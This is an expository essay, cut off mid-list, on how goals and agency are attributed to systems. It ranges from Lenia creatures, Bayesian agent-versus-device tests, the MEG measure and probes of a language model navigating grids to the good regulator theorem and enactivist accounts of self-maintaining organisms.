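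Three of the four creatures tended to turn away from the blind regions or skirt their edges, although nothing in the update rule refers to avoidance. The fourth mostly died on contact. To find out why, the experimenters placed a blind patch of three cells by three at every active point of each creature's body. A patch on one flank generally turned the creature toward the opposite side. The spots that caused the largest turns lay next to the spots that killed the creature or made it lose its form, and large turns happened only during long recoveries in which the body became badly distorted.

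Cool and colleagues explain that the attractor fixes the creature's shape but not its heading, so a disturbed creature regains its shape but may face a new direction. In three of the species, the new heading usually leads away from the disturbance, though the researchers stress that this could have been otherwise. An observer who watched only the paths would probably say that the creature wants to stay out of the dark. Under the attractor account, the creature keeps its shape, and avoiding the dark is a side effect.

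Lenia has no energy variable, so Heylighen's restriction excludes these creatures even though they show many of the classical signs. Cool and colleagues would rather drop the restriction and rank everything, including the ball in the bowl, by the complexity of its attractors. The experiment can't settle this disagreement, which is about which attractors should be called goals. Neither version accounts for someone who goes back to smoking after every attempt to quit. That person keeps returning to the same pattern but may still sincerely have the goal of stopping.

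### Agent or device?

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which Sutton borrowed for his definition of a goal, makes prediction the test instead. Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and facts about what the thing is made of. In the design stance, one uses what it was built to do. In the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do. This stance has no problem with Taylor's man in the dark, because one can predict that he will search the room from his desire for matches and his belief that there are some in it.

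*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Predicting a falling stone's path from a "desire" to reach the ground would still require explaining why it follows a parabola, so physics is simpler. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it's cold, start heating" and the goal "keep it near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A goal is a much simpler description for the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without any search. That part only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well.

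Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They consider two families of hypotheses about a moving object. A "device" follows a rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" picks actions that are good for some goal, with occasional mistakes. If both families start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{path}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed moves averaged over all the agent hypotheses, and $M_d$ is the same for the devices.

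The object in the experiments is a triangle in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If it is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which allows more than $10^{14}$ different rules. If it is an agent, it has one of only four possible goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the probability of its moves is about 1 in 82,000 if it is an agent and about 1 in 77 million if it is a device. The ratio is roughly 940 to 1, so the probability that it is an agent is 99.9%.

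The table below shows this path and others. Each score is the negative logarithm of the probability, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| Path | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| In circles, for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Along the walls, turning at each one | 20.09 | 45.55 |
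| Towards one balloon, then another, if agents can change goals | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| The same path, if agents can't change goals | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| At random, for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The method can identify an agent even when it pursues its goal inefficiently. The triangle that took nearly twice as long as necessary still counts as an agent, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a simple device would be unlikely to get there. But the result depends heavily on which hypotheses the observer included. A triangle that switches goals is classified as an agent only if the observer allowed for switching; otherwise it is classified as a device. The agent hypotheses might fit the wall-following triangle better if "avoid walls" were among the goals. The random walk has a 92% probability of being a device, although neither family of hypotheses predicts it well, because the calculation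 has no third option.

The device family can also be too broad. If it includes every possible computer program, some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so the advantage of calling any system an agent can never exceed a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, or taking account of the observer's own computing limits. Under either approach, a system counts as an agent partly because predicting it any other way would take too much computation.

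### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Often an observer has a particular goal in mind and wants to know how strongly the behaviour supports it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It starts from a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For a single decision with $n$ options, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

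$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}.$$

Here $s$ is what the agent observes and $d$ is what it does. The model policy $\pi_\beta$ favours actions with high utility and is otherwise as random as possible. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours them, so agents that pursue a goal imperfectly can also count as goal-directed.

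Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the candidate utility is $+1$ for getting the cheese and $-1$ for missing it. The calculation goes like this:

1. Find the $\beta$ whose model predicts the mouse best. This is $\log 2$, which makes the odds of approaching the cheese $2$ to $\tfrac12$, or 80%.
2. Average the logarithm of the model's predictions over what the mouse does. This is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$.
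3. Subtract the score of a coin toss, $\log \tfrac12 = -0.69$. The result is 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. If the mouse's movements can't affect whether it gets the cheese, the score is zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident, but they also describe a version that puts a minus sign on the score in such cases.

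They tested the score in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff and wind sometimes blows it off course. As they made the agent act randomly more often, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to four. The best policy's score for the true reward fell, because doing well was now easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was trying. But when they used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the true reward did, even though the policy was optimal for the true reward.

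### Many rewards, one behaviour

That mismatch is an instance of a general difficulty. Imagine a robot that moves among three docks in a row, A, B and C. At each step it can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring dock, and it then receives the reward for the dock it is at. The discount on later rewards is 0.9 per step. An observer sees the robot go from A to B, from B to C, and then stay at C. Each of these rewards makes that the best thing to do:

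| Reward at A, B, C | What the robot would care about | If dock C closes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | Only C | A and B are equally good |
| 0, 1, 2 | Being as far along the row as possible | It goes to B |
| 5, 0, 6 | C most, A nearly as much, B not at all | It goes to A |
| 0, 0, 0 | Nothing | A and B are equally good |

In the third row, the robot leaves a good dock for a worthless one because the worthless one leads to C. Staying at A forever is worth $5/(1 - 0.9) = 50$, while passing through B and then staying at C is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 60 = 54$. If the robot discounted later rewards by 0.5 instead of 0.9, the two values would be 10 and 6, and it would stay at A. So the observer must assume how much the robot discounts later rewards before using the robot's behaviour to rule out any reward of this sort.

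The row of zeros is Abel and colleagues' reward that fits any behaviour. It is the easiest to dismiss because it predicts nothing and has a MEG score of zero. The first three rows are harder to dismiss because the robot's behaviour is the only best behaviour under each of them. Any score based purely on predicting that behaviour will rank them equally.

Closing dock C separates the possible goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer can design the environments and the agent sees everything, maximises utility perfectly and keeps the same goal in every new environment. Few real agents meet all these conditions. A robot that has only seen three open docks might stop working properly when one closes, and an observer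 could then infer little about its goal from its behaviour.

### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Abel and colleagues conclude from problems like these that agency depends on a reference frame. To set the frame, an observer must choose four things, one for each condition in the paper's starting definition of agency: a boundary around the system, a set of variables for deciding what causes what, a principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a standard for what counts as adapting. For example, the boundary around a person with a stick might include the stick or leave it out. Without a principle that excludes trivial goals, an observer could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

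Abel and colleagues argue persuasively that agency depends on a frame of reference. They are less persuasive in calling the choice of frame arbitrary, because having to choose a frame doesn't make all frames equally good. Speed also depends on a frame, but physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. No comparable rules exist yet for agency. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a settled way to choose one, though they suggest predictive power as a possible principle.

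Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples challenge MEG. In one, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese. No path is better than another, so a mouse that is searching hard gets the same score as one that is wandering about. Taylor raised the same problem 75 years earlier with his example of a man looking for matches. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely we should describe a goal, since the mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. And if there are two mice, each responding to what it thinks the other will do, the calculation can quickly become unmanageable.

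They also doubt that goals can be found inside a system. In a small experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a second program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The second program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals cannot be detected inside a system, because sorting points into two classes is very different from pursuing a goal, and a program that examined the networks' activity instead of their weights might have done better.

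A good reply to the general argument is that a measure can depend on an observer's choices and still be right or wrong. "The mouse prefers cheese and acts on that preference 80% of the time" is relative to a chosen utility function, but anyone can check it by running the mouse again. Two observers who choose different utility functions can compare their predictions, which two people arguing over a film of triangles can't easily do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a version of this reply, saying that such a measure makes the interpretation explicit. It concedes that a high score shows only that the behaviour fits some objective, not that the objective is the agent's own. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures have practical uses as long as people state their assumptions. There is therefore little disagreement about the measurements themselves, and the remaining dispute is over whether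 there is some further fact inside the agent that they measure.

### Looking inside

The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes an example from Rohin Shah that shows why an observer might want to look inside a system. Two programs play noughts and crosses identically. One looks ahead through the possible games to find the best move, and the other looks its move up in a giant table. Many people feel that only the first has the goal of winning. An observer could not support that feeling with any record of play under the ordinary rules, but could by inspecting the programs.

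Arghal and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence in a study of GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model. The model was instructed to move its "body", a marker in a grid, to a goal square one step at a time. It saw the whole grid as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from completely open to maze-like. The model attempted ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, ten times each.

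The model made the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids, 78.7% on the largest, and 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

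Then the experimenters removed the door and left the key, which now did nothing. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in games. An observer who saw only those attempts might have concluded that collecting keys was the model's goal.

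For internal evidence, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce as it processes text, and trained small networks called probes to read the grid from them. The better probe correctly identified what was in each square about 70% of the time. On the largest grids, its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. The researchers then used the probe's map to test whether the model's bad moves made sense given a mistaken picture of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the probe's map.

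That is encouraging for anyone trying to distinguish a lack of knowledge from a lack of purpose, but some of the agreement would happen by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the recovered map did in almost every condition. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to limiting the probe to a single square for each position. The match improved when they allowed several candidate squares, though having more squares to choose from would improve it somewhat anyway.

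The activations also carried information about future moves. After the model had reasoned in text, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% for a random guess. The probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only a few percent of cases, compared with about one in a thousand for random guessing.

These results show that the model contains information about the goal. To test whether the model uses it, the experimenters replaced some activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's choices didn't change when they replaced activations in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had read the map. The choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the grid squares in the text or just before the model gave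 its move. Arghal and colleagues therefore leave the causal link between the internal map and the behaviour as an open problem.

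## What follows once an observer names a goal?

Once a tenant says that 19 to 21 degrees is acceptable, the thermostat can be judged to succeed or fail. According to a well-known theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, this kind of success requires a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded from the theorem that an engineer planning traffic control for an airport could start by modelling the traffic without fearing that the work would be wasted. They also concluded that the brain, so far as it succeeds in keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

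### What the 1970 proof shows

In the theorem's setup, something happens, the regulator responds, and the two together determine an outcome. One of Conant and Ashby's examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The wind and the bird's angle of flight vary, the hunter's brain responds, and the shot hits or misses. They begin with a set of good outcomes, here the hits, and say that a good regulator always produces one of them. But their proof uses a different standard, the entropy of the outcomes:

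$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of outcome $z$. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied. The best regulator is now the one that makes entropy as low as possible.

Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot equally often, and a regulator that can see the weather chooses a heater setting. On mild and hot days the room ends up at 20 degrees. On cold days the regulator tosses a coin to choose between a setting that gives 20 degrees and one that gives 17. The room is at 20 degrees five-sixths of the time, and the entropy of its temperature is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always picks the setting that gives 20 degrees on cold days, the entropy drops to zero.

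Shifting probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one lowers entropy, so the best regulator never lets the same weather lead to two different outcomes. If several settings give the same outcome, choosing among them at random doesn't raise entropy, but it adds needless complexity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to the same weather in the same way. Conant and Ashby call it a model of the weather only in this sense.

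The argument no longer depends on the goal. If the room had ended up at 17 on mild and hot days, the same argument would favour 17 on cold days too. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that almost always brings a room to 350 °F, which gives very low entropy but is useless. By this measure, our thermostat is worse than a heater stuck on "off". Our thermostat keeps the room at 19 degrees a quarter of the time, 20 half the time and 21 a quarter of the time, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. With the heater stuck on "off", the room settles at 18 and the entropy is zero. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani reports a reviewer's more charitable reading, that perhaps Conant and Ashby thought the hard part was keeping outcomes within a narrow range, and that where to put the range was a matter of choice. That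 is a sensible way for an engineer to think, but it still requires someone to choose the range.

The word "model" also means very little here. In another of Thobani's examples, the ground slopes so that a golf ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator. Its angle is the same for every location of the hole, so it is a function of the location only in a trivial sense, and nobody would call it a model of where the hole is. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so it never has to infer anything. The "every" in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper is also too strong, because they acknowledge that other regulators can be just as successful without being models. They dismiss those regulators as "unnecessarily complex".

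### Staying inside the good set

Virgo and colleagues change what it means to have a model, which lets them prove a theorem that does cover every good regulator. They use the same coupled machines as before, with agent states $X$, environment states $Y$, readout function $r$, update function $u$ and evolution function $e$. The observer's good set $G$ contains pairs $(x, y)$ of an agent state and an environment state, so it can describe an acceptable room, or an acceptable body temperature for an animal that regulates itself.

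For the tenant who wants 19 to 21 degrees, $G$ contains six pairs, since the heater may be on or off at each temperature. Being in $G$ now is no guarantee of staying there. If the heater is on at 21 degrees, the room goes to 22. Virgo and colleagues therefore call the agent a good regulator only if there is a regulating set $R$ that meets these conditions:

- $R$ is not empty.
- $R$ is closed under the dynamics, so if $(x, y)$ is in $R$, the next state $h(x, y)$ is too.
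- $R$ is contained in $G$.

A system that starts in $R$ never leaves $G$. For the thermostat,

$$R = \{(\text{on}, 19),\ (\text{on}, 20),\ (\text{off}, 20),\ (\text{off}, 21)\},$$

which is its four-step cycle. No other regulating set exists for this $G$, because the two remaining pairs in $G$ both lead straight out of it. A tenant who wants 20 to 22 degrees gets no regulating set at all, since every starting point leads to the cycle and the cycle passes through 19. For that tenant the thermostat is not a good regulator.

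### Reading beliefs into a switch

Beliefs come from looking at $R$ one agent state at a time. The belief map is

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y \in Y : (x, y) \in R\,\}.$$

When the thermostat is "on", the only temperatures in $R$ are 19 and 20, so the observer reads "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20. "Off" becomes the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs only say what is possible and carry no probabilities. The norm map treats the good set in the same way,

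$$\phi(x) = \{\,y \in Y : (x, y) \in G\,\},$$

and gives the environment states that satisfy the goal while the agent is in state $x$. Here it is 19, 20 and 21 degrees for both "on" and "off".

These sets deserve the name "beliefs" only if they change as beliefs should. Suppose a person knows that the environment is in one of the states in a set $B$, takes action $a$ and then receives sensor value $s$. The environment must now be in

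$$\text{update}(B, a, s) = \{\,y' \in Y : (y', s) = e(y, a) \text{ for some } y \in B\,\}.$$

The belief map is consistent if, for every agent state $x$ and sensor value $s$,

$$\text{update}(\psi(x), r(x), s) \subseteq \psi(u(x, s)).$$

The new belief may be vaguer than the evidence allows, which Virgo and colleagues describe as forgetting, but it may not exclude anything that the evidence leaves open. The thermostat passes:

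| Heater | Believed temperature | Next reading | What follows | Heater next | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 or 20 | 20 | 20 | on | 19 or 20 |
| on | 19 or 20 | 21 | 21 | off | 20 or 21 |
| off | 20 or 21 | 20 | 20 | off | 20 or 21 |
| off | 20 or 21 | 19 | 19 | on | 19 or 20 |

In every row, some information is lost, because the reading gives the exact temperature but the thermostat has only two states in which to store it. The other six combinations of heater state and reading can't occur if the beliefs are true. For example, if the reading is 22 while the heater is on, the set of possibilities is empty. The empty set is contained in every set, so the condition holds automatically.

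### The theorem and its proof

An agent is a "subjective good regulator" if its belief map is consistent, at least one of its states has a non-empty belief, and $\psi(x) \subseteq \phi(x)$ for every $x$. In other words, every possibility that it takes seriously is acceptable. The theorem says that the two kinds of good regulator coincide. If $G$ and $R$ make an agent a good regulator, the maps defined above make it a subjective one whose model is the environment $(Y, e)$, and the converse also holds. The proof matches the two definitions condition by condition:

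1. $R$ is non-empty exactly when some $\psi(x)$ is non-empty, because each pair in $R$ puts a $y$ into one of these sets.
2. $R$ is contained in $G$ exactly when $\psi(x) \subseteq \phi(x)$ for every $x$, which is the same statement made one agent state at a time.
3. $R$ is closed exactly when $\psi$ is consistent. Take any pair $(x, y)$ in $R$. The agent does $r(x)$, the environment moves to $y'$ and returns $s$, and the agent moves to $u(x, s)$. Closure means that the new pair is always in $R$, or in other words that $y'$ is always in $\psi(u(x, s))$. For a given $x$ and $s$, the states $y'$ that can arise in this way are exactly those in $\text{update}(\psi(x), r(x), s)$, so closure and consistency are the same condition.

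The good set $G$ appears only in the second step. It isn't used in the equations that carry the thermostat and the room from one state to the next, or in the argument that the beliefs are consistent. An observer with no opinion about which temperatures are good could still find the cycle and read beliefs into it. But that observer couldn't say that the thermostat regulates the room, or that it succeeds or fails, because those claims depend on $G$, which in this theory comes from the observer.

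The attributed beliefs can also be false even if no temperature is bad. An observer might keep the old interpretation after the thermostat's wiring is reversed. With the heater on at 20 degrees, the attributed belief implies that the next reading will be 20 or 21, but the next two readings are 19 and 18. The attributed belief is still "19 or 20", which is wrong. Only the observer can notice the error, so the thermostat has a model in the theorem's sense but still no world model.

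### Doorstops and detectives

The attribution requires very little. The same $R$ works for any larger good set, whether the tenant will accept 18 to 22 degrees or a much wider range. If every state is good, the set of all states is a regulating set, so the thermostat succeeds, and so does any other device in any other room. Our thermostat then has 25 regulating sets, namely the cycle together with various groups of states that lead into it, and each gives a different belief map. Under the largest, "on" and "off" both mean that the room is somewhere between 18 and 22 degrees, which is always true and therefore uninformative.

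Virgo and colleagues take the extreme case of a doorstop. It has one state, so it has one belief, which is the regulating set, and it only ever infers that the world was in $R$ and so is still in $R$. The world and the set may both be complicated, but the belief never changes. Similarly, for someone who wants 18 to 20 degrees, the heater stuck on "off" is a good regulator that always believes the room is between 18 and 20. The theorem allows both interpretations, but Virgo and colleagues call such models trivial and see no need to take them seriously. They treat robots that do a job with no apparent model inside the same way. The theorem implies that these robots have models, but not that the models are interesting.

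Virgo and colleagues contrast this with a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and rules out possibilities until only the culprit remains. If there are three suspects and a witness saw one of them, the cook, in another town that evening, the detective's state changes. The set of possible culprits shrinks to two, and the next question depends on which two they are. In this case, one would expect the beliefs attributed to the detective to match what the detective actually knows. The researchers put the difference down to how far a system is "intertwined" with its environment, and leave a precise account for later work.

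The thermostat falls between the two, though much closer to the doorstop, because its belief depends on its state but there are only two possible beliefs. If the tenant accepts 18 to 22 degrees, whether the belief changes depends on the observer as well as the device. It changes when the heater switches if $R$ is the four-state cycle, but never changes if $R$ is the full set of ten states. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, defines triviality exactly, but for another kind of model, a simplified version of a larger system. Such a model is trivial if the larger system splits into two parts that never affect each other and the model is one of them, so that its state gives no information about the other part.

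Something can depend on its surroundings in a non-trivial way and still not be much of a model. Thobani, who criticizes the older theorems, gives the example of a bicycle's suspension spring. The spring's length varies with the height of the ground, so anyone who knows the relation can calculate one from the other. But the spring can't show how high the ground will be next, and it never uses its length to predict anything. Thobani concludes that "mappings are relatively cheap" and that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use.

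In Wentworth's setup, a regulator receives some information and must choose what to store before it learns which of many tasks it faces. Wentworth shows that if the tasks are varied enough, and the regulator performs perfectly while storing as little as possible, what it stores must be equivalent to the probabilities that the information gives to each state of the system. With a single known goal, the regulator doesn't need to store all of this, since it can discard whatever doesn't matter for that goal.

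### How much is up to the observer?

Virgo and colleagues say that the observer chooses which system to treat as the agent, what it is trying to do, and how it is supposed to be doing it. An observer could even read the thermostat's $R$ in the other direction and attribute beliefs about the heater to the room. On that reading, the room believes that the heater is on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and is unsure at 20. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which belongs to the same research programme but considers only a system's outward behaviour, also treats the stance as optional and says that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

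Virgo and colleagues reply that the choice is still not arbitrary. Citing Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), they say that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are a real property of the system. The thermostat example supports this. Of the 1,023 ways to assign sets of temperatures to "on" and "off" without leaving both sets empty, only 25 are consistent with how the room works. If "on" means exactly 19 and "off" means exactly 21, the interpretation fails at the first step, because the room goes from 19 to 20 with the heater still on. McAllister's more general point in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* is that a pattern is an objective feature of the data but has no significance until an observer picks it out.

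This defends the beliefs better than it defends the goal. The dynamics rule out most belief maps, but the norm map does not have to meet a consistency condition, so any set of states can serve as $G$. The dynamics then determine whether the system succeeds by that standard, but not whether the standard is the right one.

Dennett's followers would also want more than consistency. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes the obvious worry that Dennett's approach gives beliefs and desires to thermometers. His answer is that the attribution counts only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. "It believes that the room is at 19 or 20" explains no more about the thermostat than "it is on" does, so on this view the table of belief updates is correct but gives no reason to think that the thermostat has beliefs.

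Virgo and colleagues suggest several ways to remove the observer. One is to study every possible boundary, every possible goal and every way of achieving it. That would avoid favouring any one goal, but it wouldn't identify which goal is the thermostat's. Another is to score the choices numerically. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes that a physical system really has a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation under which the pattern appears. This criterion could serve as a score and discard contrived readings, but a goal with a short description may still be somebody else's rather than the thermostat's.

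The remaining suggestion is to look for biological reasons to treat some goals as more basic than others. For instance, the good set could contain all the states in which the system still exists. The thermostat then can't fail, because no temperature in the room destroys it. But an animal in a room that keeps getting colder eventually leaves the good set, regardless of what anyone thinks of the temperature.

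## Do living things set their own standard of success?

The animal in the cooling room seems to fail by a standard that no observer picked. Enactivism, a school of thought in philosophy and cognitive science, builds a theory on that impression. Enactivists treat perceiving and thinking as things an organism does in its surroundings. Many, but not all, also hold that an organism's need to stay in existence makes some interactions good for it and others bad, regardless of who is watching. *Living systems* separates enactivists who start from the way organisms produce themselves, such as Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo, from those, such as Alva Noë, who only stress how an organism and its environment affect each other. The claim about good and bad comes from the first group.

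### Limits, self-production and regulation

An earlier version of this idea comes from cybernetics. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), W. Ross Ashby, who later helped prove the good regulator theorem, called variables such as body temperature and blood sugar essential because an organism dies if they leave certain limits. Viability is the range of conditions within those limits. A tenant can widen a good set by deciding that 18 degrees is acceptable, but the body temperature at which a mouse dies doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

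Limits alone don't give a thing its own standard, since even a thermostat melts if it gets hot enough. In the 1970s, Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana proposed that living things differ from machines in their autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, including the boundary between it and its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds together the ingredients for those reactions. A thermostat can sit in a drawer for years, but a working cell soon falls apart if it stops replacing its parts.

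Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that self-production is not enough to give a system its own standard of success. A system either keeps producing itself or disintegrates, and this alone doesn't make one living state better than another. He therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system can distinguish moving towards the limits of its viability from moving away from them, and when it is near those limits and getting closer, it acts in time to move away.

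Imagine two cells that fall apart when their store of sugar reaches 0. A cell gains one unit for each step it swims in sugary water and loses one for each step outside. Both cells leave the sugar with 5 units. The first never changes direction, so it dies at the fifth step. The second turns round when its store falls to 3, after two steps, and gets back to the sugar with 1 unit left. Both cells would live in a pond full of sugar, and both would be autopoietic, but only the second is adaptive.

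The second cell needs a part that detects the falling store and reverses the swimming. The philosophers Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires such a regulatory subsystem, partly decoupled from the rest of the organism, and that more complex behaviour requires a nervous system. The cell's rule looks much like the thermostat's rule of switching on at 19 degrees. But turning round helps preserve the cell, including the mechanism that made it turn, whereas the thermostat would last just as long in a cold room.

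### What it takes to be an agent

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for being an agent:

- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by building a membrane.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates its interactions according to a norm that comes from its own organisation.

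They apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell with water seeping through its membrane | Yes | No | Yes, if the seepage helps the cell | No |
| Person with a tremor from Parkinson's disease | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

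Asymmetry is the hardest condition to define. One might look for whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind supply most of it and is still acting. Statistics about which side influences the other don't settle the matter either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way after the first moment. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry as the ability to change the terms of the interaction:

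$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q.$$

Here $S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. In the third, the agent changes one of the conditions, $p$, during some period $T$. For example, the diver starts on solid ground, and a few muscle movements put her into free fall. In the middle of a field, the same movements would only make her jump.

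These conditions exclude the thermostat's room, which passed the test based on mutual influence. They also exclude the thermostat, because people decide where it ends and what it is for. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an observer can't set an agent's boundary. If an observer has to draw the line around an agent, a second observer has to draw the line around the first, and so on without end. But this shows only that at least one thing must mark itself off, and that thing could then draw the lines around everything else.

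Some researchers define agency without requiring norms. In *Interactive agential dynamics*, Brancazio (2023) counts any individual that powers its own activity as an agent. This includes self-propelled oil droplets, which gather into bands when placed between walls that are far enough apart. These bands can pass through bands moving the opposite way and then re-form. Brancazio proposes this as a working definition for studying groups, and adds goals only when an explanation needs them. It shows that scientists can study a good deal of interaction without appealing to norms, though it doesn't refute the enactive view of organisms.

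*A Matter of Time* argues that goal-directedness is not enough for agency. A system is goal-directed, in the paper's sense, if it tends to maintain the conditions it needs to stay viable. Agency begins when the system's own organisation lets it anticipate what may happen and change how it deals with its surroundings accordingly. On this view, a cell that swims away once a poison has damaged it would be goal-directed, while one that swims away from a harmless chemical because poison usually follows would come closer to being an agent.

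The paper criticises simpler accounts because flames, hurricanes and thermostats also show stable or recurring behaviour, and it counts the 2009 definition among the accounts that are too permissive. This is a little harsh, since the 2009 conditions already require a norm that comes from the system itself, which the thermostat lacks. The two accounts differ more clearly on whether an agent has to anticipate.

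### From staying alive to keeping a habit

Much of what people do has little to do with keeping their cells intact. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for a second kind of self-maintenance in behaviour itself. They start with habits, which reinforce themselves much as water deepens a riverbed that then channels more water. Repeating a movement strengthens the nerves and muscles behind it, and sometimes rearranges the surroundings, so that the person is more likely to repeat it. A habit therefore has a minimal norm, which is to continue. But a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. Only a network of habits that support or hinder one another forms an identity that can hold together or break down.

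Goals connect particular movements to this web. Barandiaran and Rama, like Heylighen, think of goals as attractors, but they see two problems with the simple version of this idea. If a system's goal were whatever state it ends up in, the system could never fail, and every organism's main goal would be to die. Also, people usually stop pursuing a goal once they reach it, whereas a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl stays there.

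Their solution is to treat a goal as a temporary attractor that constrains many movements at once. They compare it to a low point in an elastic sheet on which a ball is rolling. The slope guides the ball, the ball's weight bends the sheet, and clamps or props can reshape the sheet further. Once the agent reaches the goal, the sheet changes shape and the pull disappears. In this comparison, the agent is the whole organisation that shapes the sheet, and the ball only shows where the agent's behaviour is heading.

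The account is better than the simple version at handling the case of a smoker who keeps failing to quit. The smoker has a self-sustaining habit that conflicts with a goal supported by much of the rest of the web. The account also allows for goals that nobody can reach, such as a musician's dream of playing in a concert hall that no longer exists. But in mathematics an attractor is normally something the system approaches. Barandiaran and Rama mention some candidates for a more flexible notion but leave the precise mathematics for another occasion, so it is unclear what kind of attractor an unreachable goal would be.

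They then give three requirements for goal-directed behaviour:

1. **Initiation.** The goal has to shape the behaviour from the start. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note while out walking wasn't walking towards it, but bending down to pick it up is directed at the note.
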